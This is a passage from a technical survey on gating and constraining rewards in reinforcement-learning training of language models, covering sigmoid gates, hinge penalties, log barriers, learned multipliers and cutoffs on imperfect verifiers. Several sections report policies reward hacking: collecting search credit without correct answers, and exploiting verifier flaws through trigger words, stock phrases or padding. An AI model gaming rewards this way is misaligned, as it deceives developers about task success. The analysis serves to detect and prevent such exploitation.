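Verma makes a more specific argument for smooth gates, based on training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. The original reward was a weighted sum that included F1 (the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one), credit for using retrieved evidence, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. By step 1,000 the model had raised its training score to about 0.50 by collecting credit for its search behaviour without answering correctly, and its accuracy on separate questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

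The replacement multiplies the behavioural terms, which sum to a, by a gate that depends on F1, written f:

$$R=f+f\,\sigma(f)\,a,\qquad \sigma(f)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}.$$

The product f·σ(f) is called SiLU or Swish. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped, and argues that a hard 0/1 gate would have made updates unstable near the boundary, while the smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable.

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO never differentiate the reward, so differentiability can't be the reason the gate works. This reward also isn't differentiable with respect to the words in the answer. Although the gate is a smooth function of F1, F1 itself jumps when one word replaces another.

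The formula also does little smoothing. As F1 goes from 0 to 1, σ(f) rises only from 0.5 to 0.73, so the gate is close to a straight line. At an F1 of 0.5, the gate is at 43% of its full value, compared with 50% when multiplying by F1 alone. The gate is useful because F1 gives partly correct answers partial credit, which produces more variation in reward and fewer tied groups. This benefit, which Verma also points out, doesn't depend on differentiability.

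Levy and Ermon's method differentiates the reward, so it needs a smooth one. They also trained A3C, a standard policy-gradient method which doesn't differentiate the reward, and report that it gave comparable results with the smoothed rewards. This was a small test on simple control tasks, but the result is what the theory predicts.

The ablations in Verma's book compare the gate with an ungated sum, which did worse, and with a constant weight, which did worst. These results support making the behavioural terms depend on correctness. None of the ablations uses a 0/1 gate, so they can't show that smoothness helped.

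This gate has the problem with negative rewards described above, because three of its four behavioural terms are penalties. An agent that answers incorrectly after dozens of pointless searches has an F1 of 0, so it receives no penalty for them. A fully correct answer gets a reward of 1 + 0.73a, which is below zero if a is less than −1.37. Whether the penalties ever became that large depends on their weights. If the gate applied only to the reward for using evidence, wrong answers would be penalised for pointless searches too. A correct answer could still fall below zero, but it would always score higher than a wrong one with the same penalties.

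Smoothness does matter for a gate that training differentiates. PPO and GRPO can reuse responses from a slightly older version of the policy, weighting each one by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, which depends on the parameters being trained. Standard implementations clip this ratio to a band, and a sample contributes no gradient once its ratio has left the band in the direction of the update. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces the clip with a smooth curve. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained stably with this method, while training with two hard-clipping methods collapsed early.

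*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) varies the sharpness of a similar gate on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. The widest gate reached a return of 1,026, an intermediate one 1,959 and the sharpest 1,756, compared with about 1,630 for PPO. The sweep used a single random seed. Both results concern how much weight training gives to old samples, so they are not evidence about gates on reward scores.

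### Ablations that favour a hard gate

Two experiments compare hard and soft gates on a reward, and the hard gate did better in both. One is the mathematics study described earlier, *H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026). Its soft gate lets wrong proofs keep some of the process score, which is the credit for reasoning that looks well structured.

| Gate | Accuracy | Wrong answers with a high process score |
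|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65% | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 34.2% |

Tu and colleagues treat the wrong answers counted in the last column as false training signals and describe the hard gate as eliminating them. It does so by construction, because it keeps every wrong answer's process score out of the reward, whatever the policy writes. The zero is therefore weak evidence that the policy behaves better. The fall from 34.2% to 18.7% is more informative, since wrong answers could earn credit in both cases.

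The difference in accuracy is also less reliable than it looks. Three training runs with the hard gate solved 20, 21 and 22 of the 46 test problems, and the soft gate's accuracy corresponds to 19. Hard gates with other weights and scales for the process score reached between 39.37% and 42.75%. That range includes the soft gate's accuracy, so adjusting those two settings mattered about as much as the choice of gate.

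The training setup may explain the soft gate's weakness. Tu and colleagues used GRPO with groups of two. When both proofs in a group are wrong, a hard gate produces a tie and no update, while a soft gate produces a full-strength update towards whichever proof looks better.

In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to write programs that choose the most valuable combination of items, subject to rules about which items require or exclude each other. The main part of the reward is the value of the selection, scaled between 0 and 1. The hard gate sets this part to zero if the selection breaks any rule. The soft gate subtracts a fixed amount from it for each violation, down to a minimum of zero.

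Over three random seeds, 97.8% of selections were valid with the hard gate and 57.4% with the soft one. Massoudi and colleagues also measured how far each selection's value fell short of the best known, counting an invalid selection as a shortfall of 100%. The average shortfall was 4.09% with the hard gate and 43.50% with the soft one, and invalid selections account for nearly all of the soft gate's figure. Among valid selections, the average shortfall works out at about 2% with either gate.

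This pattern would arise if higher value could make up for violations in the reward. Suppose each violation subtracts 0.1. A selection worth 0.9 with two violations then gets 0.7, more than a valid selection worth 0.6. A larger penalty might have prevented this, but the published comparison includes only one penalty size. The setup is also sensitive to scaling. When Massoudi and colleagues changed only how they scaled the selection's value, the hard gate's pass rate fell from 97.8% to an average of 70.4%, with large differences between seeds.

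Conditions here favoured the hard gate. Training used groups of 64, and 86% of the groups contained at least one valid selection. Early in training, an average of 23 programs in each group passed. A separate, smaller reward term outside the gate deducted for each violation, so when every selection in a group was invalid, those with fewer violations could still score higher.

### What the leaked credit pays for

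There appears to be no published ablation in which a soft gate on a reward score beats a hard one with everything else held equal. The closest is *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026), which gates a distillation signal that pulls a small model towards a teacher's outputs. On school mathematics problems, the average reward over the last 20 steps was 0.881 with the gentlest gate, 0.844 with a hard gate and 0.850 with plain GRPO. The hard gate also let through less of the signal, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the gate's shape from that of its strength. Among soft gates of about equal strength, the gentlest still did better than the sharpest, which reached 0.847.

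Evidence for graded rewards in general comes from tasks where passes were rare or absent. In the programming puzzles described earlier, a policy started learning when rewarded for the share of tests it passed, but not under a strict reward. The graded reward rose as the policy got closer to passing. In the two ablations that favour hard gates, passes were fairly common, and the leaked credit could rise without the policy getting closer to passing.

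When the reward is r·G(s), a failing response can earn more by raising either its gating score s or the gated reward r. If G is a sigmoid of width T, raising s by one unit far below the cutoff multiplies G by about e^(1/T), which is 7.4 at T = 0.5. The policy then gains most by moving towards the cutoff, unless it can raise r by a similar factor. At T = 2 the factor is only 1.6, so improving r may be easier.

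In *H²R* the gating score is either 0 or 1, so a soft gate has no intermediate values to reward. Any credit a wrong proof receives depends on r, its apparent quality. In the selection problem the number of violations is a graded score, but breaking a rule can also raise the selection's value, so reducing violations can conflict with increasing value.

A developer who needs a signal on the failing side can avoid this conflict by keeping the hard gate on r and adding a small separate reward that depends only on s, as Massoudi and colleagues did with their deduction for each violation. If the gating score is continuous, the developer can use a hinge penalty on the shortfall instead.

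## Hinge penalties, log barriers and learned multipliers

A hinge penalty lowers the reward of a failing response in proportion to its distance from the cutoff and does not change the reward of passing responses. A log barrier rewards passing responses for being farther from the cutoff, and a learned multiplier changes how much the gating score counts during training. All three remove the jump in reward at the cutoff, because the other reward counts on both sides of it. Only the barrier also moves the optimum away from the cutoff.

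### A penalty on the shortfall

If r is the other reward, a hinge penalty with weight λ gives

$$R = r-\lambda\,\max(0,\;\tau-s).$$

In the running example, the policy starts one unit below the cutoff and loses c = 0.2 of other reward for each unit it raises its score. Each unit also reduces the penalty by λ until the score reaches the cutoff, after which the penalty stops falling. The optimum is therefore exactly the cutoff for any λ above 0.2 and the starting point for any λ below 0.2.

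The corner in the penalty makes this possible. If the penalty were λ times the square of the shortfall, its slope would shrink near the cutoff, and the policy would stop c/(2λ) short of it, which is 0.1 at λ = 1. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) makes this objection to penalties on violations: their optima often violate the constraint and approach it only as the weight grows. The hinge avoids this problem once λ is large enough.

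With a hinge penalty, scores still cluster at the threshold, because a passing response gains nothing from a higher score. As with a hard gate, this happens even across prompts with different trade-offs, as long as the penalty weight λ exceeds the other reward lost per unit of score gained.

The hinge helps mainly on the failing side of the threshold. The next table compares it with a hard gate worth 1, using noise of 0.5 and λ = 0.5. The gradients exclude the 0.2 of other reward that the policy loses per unit. As before, the number of responses is how many training needs for the gradient to be twice its standard error.

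| Average score below the cutoff | Hard gate: gradient | Responses needed | Hinge: gradient | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 17 | 0.42 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 168 | 0.49 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 0.0003 | about 127,000 | 0.50 | 8 |

The hinge gradient equals λ times the share of responses that fail, so it levels off at 0.5 far below the cutoff, where the hard gate's gradient vanishes. One unit below the cutoff, the policy gains 0.49 per unit under the hinge and loses 0.20, so it climbs. Under the hard gate it gains only 0.11, so it drifts down. The hinge has no local minimum on the failing side at any noise level.

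Noise also moves the optimum. At the optimum, λ times the policy's failure rate equals c, so the failure rate is c/λ, which is 40% at λ = 0.5 and 10% at λ = 2. A λ of about 4 matches the hard gate's 5% failure rate, and both designs then have a safety margin of about 0.8. If λ is below 0.4, the optimal average score is below the cutoff.

With a hinge penalty, a response that misses the threshold may still earn more total reward than one that passes. Suppose a response falls 0.1 short but earns 0.5 more of the other reward, perhaps because it includes one harmful but useful detail. Its penalty is 0.1λ, so the passing response earns more only if λ is above 5, although 0.2 was enough when the trade-off was gradual.

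A KL penalty makes near misses common under a hinge. In the earlier example, with β at one third and a cutoff of 1.5, a hard gate with a flat reward raises the pass rate to 59% and leaves 4% of responses as near misses, meaning within half a unit below the cutoff. A hinge with λ = 1 and an otherwise flat reward raises the pass rate to 50% and leaves 33% as near misses. At λ = 2 the figures are 71% and 27%. Whether these near-miss rates are acceptable depends on how bad a near miss is.

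### A hinge on the average cost

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a hinge to train a language model, but apply it to the average cost. They maximise

$$J_R-\lambda\,\max(0,\,J_C),$$

where J_R is the average helpfulness reward and J_C is the average cost minus its limit. While the average is over the limit, each update includes a term that lowers the cost. Once the average is within the limit, the term disappears.

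Their theorem bounds how far the penalised optimum can exceed the limit. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, and the penalised optimum must score at least as well, so its penalty can't be larger than the extra reward it gets. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the excess is at most R_max/λ. The theorem allows rewards as low as −R_max, in which case the same argument gives a bound of 2R_max/λ.

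The bound is very conservative. With R_max at 1, it requires a λ of at least 100 to guarantee an excess below 0.01, but in the noise-free running example any λ above 0.2 removes the excess. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed weight and report that it keeps safety high.

Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for satisfying its constraint only on average, but they apply their own hinge to the average, so very safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues prevent this by applying the hinge to each response before averaging. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety in expectation, and argue that a worst-case constraint on every response would make training brittle. Penalising each response for its own excess over the limit is stricter than constraining the average but less strict than a worst-case constraint.

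Human evaluators preferred the model trained with the hinge in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its training also used a new cost model, fitted to safe and unsafe labels instead of comparisons between responses, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the hinge.

### A barrier on the passing side

A log barrier adds μ log(s − τ) to the reward. Close to the cutoff the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which keeps the policy away. In the running example, the payoff is

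$$\mu\log(s-\tau)-c\,(s-s_0),$$

and its slope is μ/(s − τ) − c. The optimum is μ/c above the cutoff, or 0.25 for μ = 0.05. If a unit of score loses only 0.1 of other reward, the margin doubles to 0.5, and if it loses 0.4, the margin halves. The barrier thus spreads out the pile-up that a hinge would create. As μ shrinks, the optimum approaches the cutoff, in line with the general result in *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) that the solution converges to the constrained optimum.

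The log barrier is undefined for a failing response, because s − τ is negative and has no logarithm. A program that used only the slope formula, μ/(s − τ), would push the score further down, because the slope is then negative. Noise makes some failures unavoidable. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the average score is 0.25 above the cutoff, 31% of responses fail, and raising the average never reduces that to zero.

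Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, apply the barrier to an average instead. Interior-point policy optimisation adds this term to the PPO objective for each limit d on an average cost J_C:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log(d-J_C).$$

Here 1/t replaces μ, so a larger t gives a weaker barrier. The paper proves that with m constraints, the barrier lowers the best achievable objective by at most m/t. In the running example with t = 20, this bound is 0.05, and the policy loses exactly this amount by stopping 0.25 above the cutoff. The proof assumes that any point with zero gradient minimizes the Lagrangian (the objective plus weighted constraints), which is true for convex problems but not for neural networks in general.

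One experiment shows how a barrier behaves when safety requires giving up little reward. A simulated agent collects apples and has to avoid bombs, with a loose limit of one bomb per episode on average. A policy trained with CPO, a method that solves a constrained problem at each update, settled at about one bomb, slightly more than the 0.8 of an untrained policy. The interior-point policy settled at about 0.25, and both earned almost as much as policies trained without a limit. The interior-point policy's wide margin fits the formula, in which the margin μ/c grows when each unit of safety loses little reward.

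The main version of the task had a limit of 0.1 bombs. An untrained policy collected about 0.8, so training started where the logarithm is undefined, and the published algorithm has no separate rule for that case. Applying the barrier to an average instead of to each response also does not constrain individual responses, so the same 31% of them would still fail in the running example.

A relaxed barrier fixes the starting problem. *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021), which applies the idea to vehicles, uses the logarithm until the distance to the boundary falls to a small number κ, then switches to a smooth function that is also defined when the constraint is violated. The simplest replacement is a straight line that matches the logarithm's slope at κ, which is μ/κ. If μ and κ are both 0.05, the slope is 1, so the penalty is a hinge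 with λ = 1 on the failing side and a log barrier on the passing side. In the running example, this keeps the optimum at 0.25 above the cutoff.

Other methods start from a policy that meets the constraint and aim never to violate it. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) does this by following the gradient of the barrier objective. The method needs no separately learned multiplier, but it divides by an estimate of the distance to the limit. If the noise per response has a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating a distance of 0.25 to within 10% takes about 400 responses. Estimating a distance of 0.025 to within 10% takes about 40,000, and a poor estimate can have the wrong sign.

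A weaker barrier therefore brings the policy closer to the limit but makes training there more delicate. *CSPO* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a larger t approximates the hard constraint better but makes gradients near the boundary steeper. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) modifies the PPO loss to keep the policy near the central path, the curve that the optimum follows as the barrier weakens. The paper reports better performance and tighter constraint enforcement than existing methods that train on the policy's own samples.

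### Why a learned multiplier oscillates

A developer who uses a hinge has to choose λ in advance. A learned multiplier starts from any value and rises while the policy violates the constraint, then falls while there is slack. In the running example, the objective is

$$-c\,(s-s_0)+\lambda\,(s-\tau),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The policy raises s when λ is greater than c and lowers it when λ is less than c. After each policy update, training adds a small multiple of τ − s to λ, then sets λ to zero if the result is negative. s and λ both stop changing only when s = τ and λ = 0.2, so the optimum is again the cutoff.

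Getting there is hard because each quantity responds to the other with a delay. Suppose s and λ adjust at the same speed, in very small steps, and λ starts at zero. The policy stays one unit below the cutoff until λ reaches 0.2, then begins to climb. λ has grown to 1.2 by the time the policy reaches the cutoff, so the policy keeps climbing. It turns back one unit above the cutoff, when λ has fallen back to 0.2.

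The multiplier λ then falls to zero and the score drifts down to the cutoff. Once the score is below the cutoff, λ starts to rise again. The two then cycle indefinitely, the score between 0.2 below and 0.2 above the cutoff and λ between 0 and 0.4. Over a full cycle, the score and λ average exactly their correct values, the cutoff and 0.2 respectively, but a developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may get a policy that violates the constraint.

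Making the multiplier λ adapt four times as fast halves the swings in the score but makes λ more sensitive to noise. The swings die out if each extra unit of score reduces other reward by more than the last, as can happen under a KL penalty, but they are undamped if the trade-off is linear.

Fan and colleagues describe these coupled updates as sensitive and prone to oscillation. One remedy they mention, the PID-Lagrangian method, is adapted from control engineering. It adds terms that depend on the current violation and its rate of change, but has more settings to tune. Their own method computes a new coefficient from the current gradients instead of storing a multiplier. In the running example, the coefficient is 0.2 + η(τ − s), where η is the strength of the push towards the limit. The 0.2 cancels the loss of other reward, so the score moves straight to the cutoff.

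They also point out that once an ordinary multiplier has reached zero, it can't push a policy back towards a limit. Only the other reward can do that, and if its gradient is weak, the policy can remain well inside the limit.

### Multipliers in language-model training

In 2023, *Safe RLHF* applied this approach to language models. The paper first states the constraint for every possible response, then replaces it with a limit on the average cost because the original is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. An adjustable constant d tightens or loosens that limit. In the running example with a noise of 0.5, the limit on the average would have to be about 0.8 above the cutoff to keep failures to 5%.

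Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ from a moving average of the cost model's scores. The average smooths out noise but also delays the response, which causes the oscillation. Dividing the policy's loss by 1 + λ keeps updates from growing with the multiplier. At λ = 4, for example, the helpfulness reward has a weight of 20% and the cost 80%. After three rounds of training, human evaluators rated the 7-billion-parameter model more helpful and less harmful, and the changing multiplier did better than fixed weights.

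Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to stop a policy from scoring too high. They trained GPT-2 on everyday conversations with two imperfect reward measures, one for word overlap with a reference reply and one for matching its intent. Each measure had a level beyond which higher scores went with worse performance on other metrics. They wanted the policy to reach both levels and stop there, so threshold hugging was intended.

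A multiplier that can't go below zero is poorly suited to holding a score near a set level, because it stops acting once the score reaches that level. In the experiment, the score for intent continued to rise past its level. A second version allowed negative multipliers, which push a score down when it is too high, and it held both scores near their levels. Both versions beat ordinary PPO on the evaluation metrics, and the second was slightly better at the end. The second version also stayed more stable than PPO when training lasted three times as long, though that comparison used only three seeds.

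Moskovitz and colleagues had to work around several instabilities. To bound the multipliers, they passed them through a sigmoid, or through a similar curve from −1 to 1 when negative values were allowed. Such curves can make a multiplier slow to react: with a sigmoid, a stored value of 5 gives a weight of 0.993, and the value has to fall to zero before the weight halves. Using little momentum in the updates reduced this problem. Early in training, the learned value predictions were also too inaccurate to show whether the policy met a constraint, so the researchers used the rewards the policy had collected instead.

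Under simplifying assumptions, theory guarantees that the averages of the policies and multipliers converge, as they do in the cycle above, but not that the final policy does. Pandit and colleagues argue that a developer can't practically average the parameters of a large model over training.

Recent work tries to make multipliers converge or to avoid them. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims for a convergence guarantee on the final policy. Optimistic methods typically update with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, to anticipate the next change and damp the cycle. Pandit and colleagues return to a fixed penalty. SafeDPO, one of the successors listed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. That paper's own method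 leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the model writes.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, make a different objection to the approach of Moskovitz and colleagues. They argue that minimising the distance from the starting model keeps the policy too close to it, so the policy misses better responses that the reward model could still judge reliably. Their alternative penalises only responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Their objection concerns the choice of objective, so a better multiplier update would not answer it.

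### Rewards that flatten above a chosen level

A developer can also reshape each score so that low values matter a great deal and high values matter little. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace a reward model's score s with

$$u=\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-\tau)}},$$

where τ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Far below τ, the transformed reward rises by almost 1 for each unit of score. At τ the slope is one half, and far above it the reward is nearly flat, so the curve is a hinge with a rounded corner.

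In the running example, the optimum is 1.39 above the cutoff, where the slope has fallen to 0.2. This margin becomes 2.20 if each unit of score loses 0.1 of other reward, and 0.41 if it loses 0.4. At the starting point, the policy gains 0.73 per unit of score and loses 0.2, so it raises its score, and there is no local minimum to stop it.

Reward models trained on comparisons use the sigmoid of the difference between two responses' scores as the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. If a response counts as good when people prefer it to the reference response, u is the logarithm of the probability that it is good. The sum of the transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness is the logarithm of a product of two sigmoid gates. If people judge the two qualities independently, that product is the probability that a response is good in both respects.

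Wang, Nagpal and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses. The first beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each property, and the second with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The two tie when their raw scores are added. With a KL penalty of strength 1, adding the transformed scores instead multiplies the probability of the more balanced first response, relative to the second, by 1.8.

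They trained a small PaLM 2 model with both kinds of reward. At every distance from the starting model, the version trained on the transformed reward won more comparisons, as judged by a larger reward model and a prompted language model. It also produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores, as expected from a reward that flattens above a certain level. It was less likely to use shortcuts such as formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

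The level had to be set for each prompt. When it was zero for every prompt, the transform did worse than the raw reward. Subtracting the reference score without flattening the reward made no difference, because the subtraction shifts all the rewards for a prompt equally.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their curve from economics, where an extra unit of a good is worth less to someone who already has plenty. Their preferred version is

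$$u=\begin{cases}\log(s-\tau+1) & \text{if } s>\tau,\\ 2\,(s-\tau) & \text{if } s\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

The slope is 2 below the cutoff, drops to 1 just above it and then declines gradually. In the running example, the policy would climb to 4 units above the cutoff. It would settle exactly at the cutoff only if raising the score by one unit reduced other reward by between 1 and 2.

They applied this curve to the harmlessness score of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and left the helpfulness score unchanged. Compared with a model trained on the plain sum, the resulting model had a win rate of 75% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, as judged by a language model. These rates exclude ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, so the new model won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost 11%.

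This improvement could be due entirely to variation between training runs. In the paper's parameter search, some runs transformed the helpfulness score instead, and two of these used settings that only add a constant to the reward, which doesn't change which responses score higher. On the test set, one of the two had win rates of 47% for harmlessness and 57% for helpfulness. The other had 75% and 52%, the same as the preferred version.

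The ablations are also hard to interpret. Without the flattening above the cutoff, the win rates were 65% and 60%, almost as good on average. Without the steeper slope below it, the model became evasive and its win rate on helpfulness fell to 7%, even though removing that slope reduces the weight on harmlessness. The 2024 experiments, which tested many strengths of the KL penalty, are stronger evidence for concave transforms.

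### The designs side by side

The next table uses the running example without noise. The multiplier's constraint applies to the average score.

| Design | Optimum | Signal below the cutoff | Credit above the cutoff | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | At the cutoff | None, and with noise it fades quickly with distance | None for a higher score | Training gets stuck on the failing side |
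| Sigmoid of width 0.5 | 1.03 above | Strongest near the cutoff, weak far below | Small and shrinking | Failing responses collect part of the gated reward |
| Hinge with λ above 0.2 | At the cutoff | Constant slope of λ | None | The policy stays below the cutoff if λ is too small |
| Log barrier with μ = 0.05 | 0.25 above | Undefined | Large near the cutoff, then shrinking | Training can't start from a failing policy |
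| Learned multiplier | Average at the cutoff | Grows for as long as the violation lasts | λ per unit, until λ falls to zero | Scores oscillate, and single responses can fail while the average passes |

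## Where to set the cutoff on an imperfect gating model

All of these designs need a cutoff, and a learned gating model will pass some bad responses and reject some good ones. Moving the cutoff changes how many bad responses pass and which ones, and training can then make those responses more common.

### The cutoff and the decision boundary

A gating model's decision boundary is the score at which a response is equally likely to be good or bad. If the score is the probability that a response is safe, the boundary is 0.5. The cutoff is a separate choice. For example, Llama 2's cutoff of 0.15 lets through many responses that, judging by their scores, are more likely unsafe than safe.

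A cutoff below the boundary makes sense if failing a good response does more damage than passing a bad one. If the scores are accurate probabilities, 0.15 is the best cutoff when failing a good response does about 5.7 times as much damage as passing a bad one (0.85/0.15).

The boundary also depends on the mix of responses. Suppose a safety model's scores are accurate on a test set where half the responses are unsafe, but only 10% of responses to ordinary prompts are unsafe. The odds that an ordinary response is safe are then nine times what its score implies. This puts the true boundary at 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.15, where a response has a 61% chance of being safe, is slightly too strict. Precision changes with the mix for the same reason, even before any training.

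### How training changes the error rates

Suppose that 10% of the reference policy's responses are unsafe, and that the Llama 2 cutoff has its reported precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.55 on the policy's responses. Of 1,000 responses, 55 unsafe ones fail and 45 pass, so 4.5% of all responses are false acceptances. About 7 safe responses also fail. The other 938 responses pass, and about 5% of those are unsafe.

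If all passing responses earn the same reward, 5% of passes are still unsafe at the optimum under a KL penalty. If the unsafe ones earn a gated reward 2β higher, the factor exp(reward/β) multiplies their odds by e², or about 7.4, and they make up 27% of passes. A helpfulness score could easily favour them, because a risky answer often contains more of what the user asked for. With β at 0.01, a reward difference of only 0.02 is enough to cause this increase.

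The next table adds the assumption that a safe passing response earns 3β more than a failing one.

| | Before training | After, equal rewards for passes | After, 2β more for unsafe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of passes | 5% | 5% | 27% |
| Unsafe share of all responses | 10% | 5% | 27% |
| Recall | 55% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Precision | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Recall collapses in both cases, because training removes the unsafe responses that the gate catches and keeps the ones it misses. Low recall on a trained policy's outputs is therefore not, by itself, a sign of exploitation. The share of passing responses that are unsafe is more informative, but a developer needs another source of labels to measure it.

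Published error rates rarely account for this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that check responses during training, and found that almost all the error rates came from fixed sets of outputs. In one study, a verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, describes the same problem within training. Training moves outputs towards the region where the verifier is wrong, so a correction made once stops working after the next round.

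### Growth without a reward advantage

The formula for the optimal policy implies that false acceptances can't become more likely relative to good responses unless they earn more reward. In actual training they can, even when every pass earns the same reward, because updates change parameters that many responses share.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this case for a pass-or-fail reward, assuming exact gradients and a verifier that never rejects a correct response. Let p be the pass rate and q the share of passing responses that are wrong. The policy then answers correctly with probability p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.05 to 0.25, the reward rises but the rate of correct answers falls from 57% to 52.5%.

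They also derive when q grows. Let g_G, g_H and g_N be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, false acceptances and rejected responses. The wrong share of passes grows exactly when

$$(g_H-g_G)\cdot(g_G-g_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert g_H-g_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive when the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour false acceptances over correct responses. The second term is never negative and, for given gradients, increases with q, so false acceptances can lead to more false acceptances.

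In a toy policy with one response of each kind and a separate parameter for each, the left-hand side is 2q − 1, so false acceptances gain share only if they already make up more than half of passes. A share of 5% would shrink. In a language model, confident wording might make both correct and wrong answers more likely to pass. If training makes the wording more confident and this helps wrong answers more, their share can grow from any starting level.

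A developer can't detect this growth from the verifier's rewards. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record looks the same whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, so reward curves can't show whether a cutoff is too lenient. They propose auditing some accepted responses for correctness and using the results to adjust the updates. In their language-model experiment, verifier reward rose while correctness fell, and the adjustment reversed the trend. *No Free Checker* describes a check that takes less work. It extends the earlier idea of a second safety model to a panel of verifiers that were never used in training. The developer runs the passing outputs through the panel and reports the share it rejects.

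### Lenient and strict cutoffs

Moving the cutoff changes the kind of error, as this example shows. Suppose good responses have gating scores that average 2.5 and bad ones average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% of responses are bad. One bad response in 100 contains a phrase the gating model overrates so much that the response scores 5. At a cutoff of 0.13, about 45% of bad responses pass, as in the Llama 2 illustration. In the table, bad responses that pass again get 2β more reward than good ones.

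| Cutoff | Pass rate before training | Bad share of passes before | Bad share of passes after | Share of bad passes with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 94% | 4.8% | 27% | 2% |
| 1.25 | 82% | 1.4% | 9.5% | 9% |
| 2.5 | 45% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 62% |
| 3.5 | 14% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 98% |
| 4.5 | 2% | 4.7% | 27% | over 99.9% |

With the most lenient cutoff, about 70% of the bad responses that pass score within one unit of the cutoff. These are ordinary bad responses, and training favours them because of their gated reward. Raising the cutoff to 2.5 removes nearly all of them. Raising it further removes good responses faster than bad ones, because the remaining bad ones contain the phrase that the gating model overrates and still pass. At 4.5, bad responses make up the same share of passes as they did at the most lenient cutoff.

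Strict cutoffs also weaken the learning signal. With eight responses per group, the share of groups with no pass is under 1% at a cutoff of 2.5, 29% at 3.5 and 84% at 4.5. The table probably understates the danger at strict cutoffs, since a single phrase may be easier for a network to learn than whatever makes a good response score above 4.5. The best cutoff depends on how common such phrases are, which a developer usually doesn't know.

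### Experiments with verifiers that make mistakes

No published experiment appears to vary the cutoff on a learned gating model and count false acceptances after training. The experiment that trained box-drawing policies with cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.75 had the right design, but its score had no errors for the policies to exploit. The best evidence comes from verifiers that make different kinds of errors.

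If a verifier errs at random, its usefulness depends mainly on J, the share of correct responses it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. In the example above, J is 0.54 at a cutoff of 0.13 and 0.48 at 2.5, although the errors at the lenient cutoff are mostly bad responses accepted and those at the strict one are mostly good responses rejected. In a code-generation experiment reported by Gupta and Joshi, with J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. This slightly favours a stricter cutoff.

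Errors that a policy can learn to trigger matter much more. In another experiment in the survey, researchers altered a verifier for arithmetic tasks to accept wrong answers that had a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a feature that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much a feature raised the chance of passing and how often the untrained policy produced it.

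Similar failures occur even when no flaw has been introduced deliberately. One policy trained against a language-model judge came to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Raising the cutoff on a judge's score would prevent these failures only if such outputs scored lower than good ones. Other false acceptances can be fairly harmless. In one study with incomplete software tests, they inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely affected accuracy on held-out problems.

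*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares verifier scores with exact ones during training. When the verifier erred towards acceptance, the gap between its score and the true score widened from the first steps in both runs. When it erred towards rejection, the trained policy was better than its reward indicated. The policy trained with the accepting verifier exploited it by padding its answers. On new tasks, this policy found 97% of the correct items, up from 80%, without becoming more precise. It still had the best combined score, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen it.

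### The cutoff that maximises average utility

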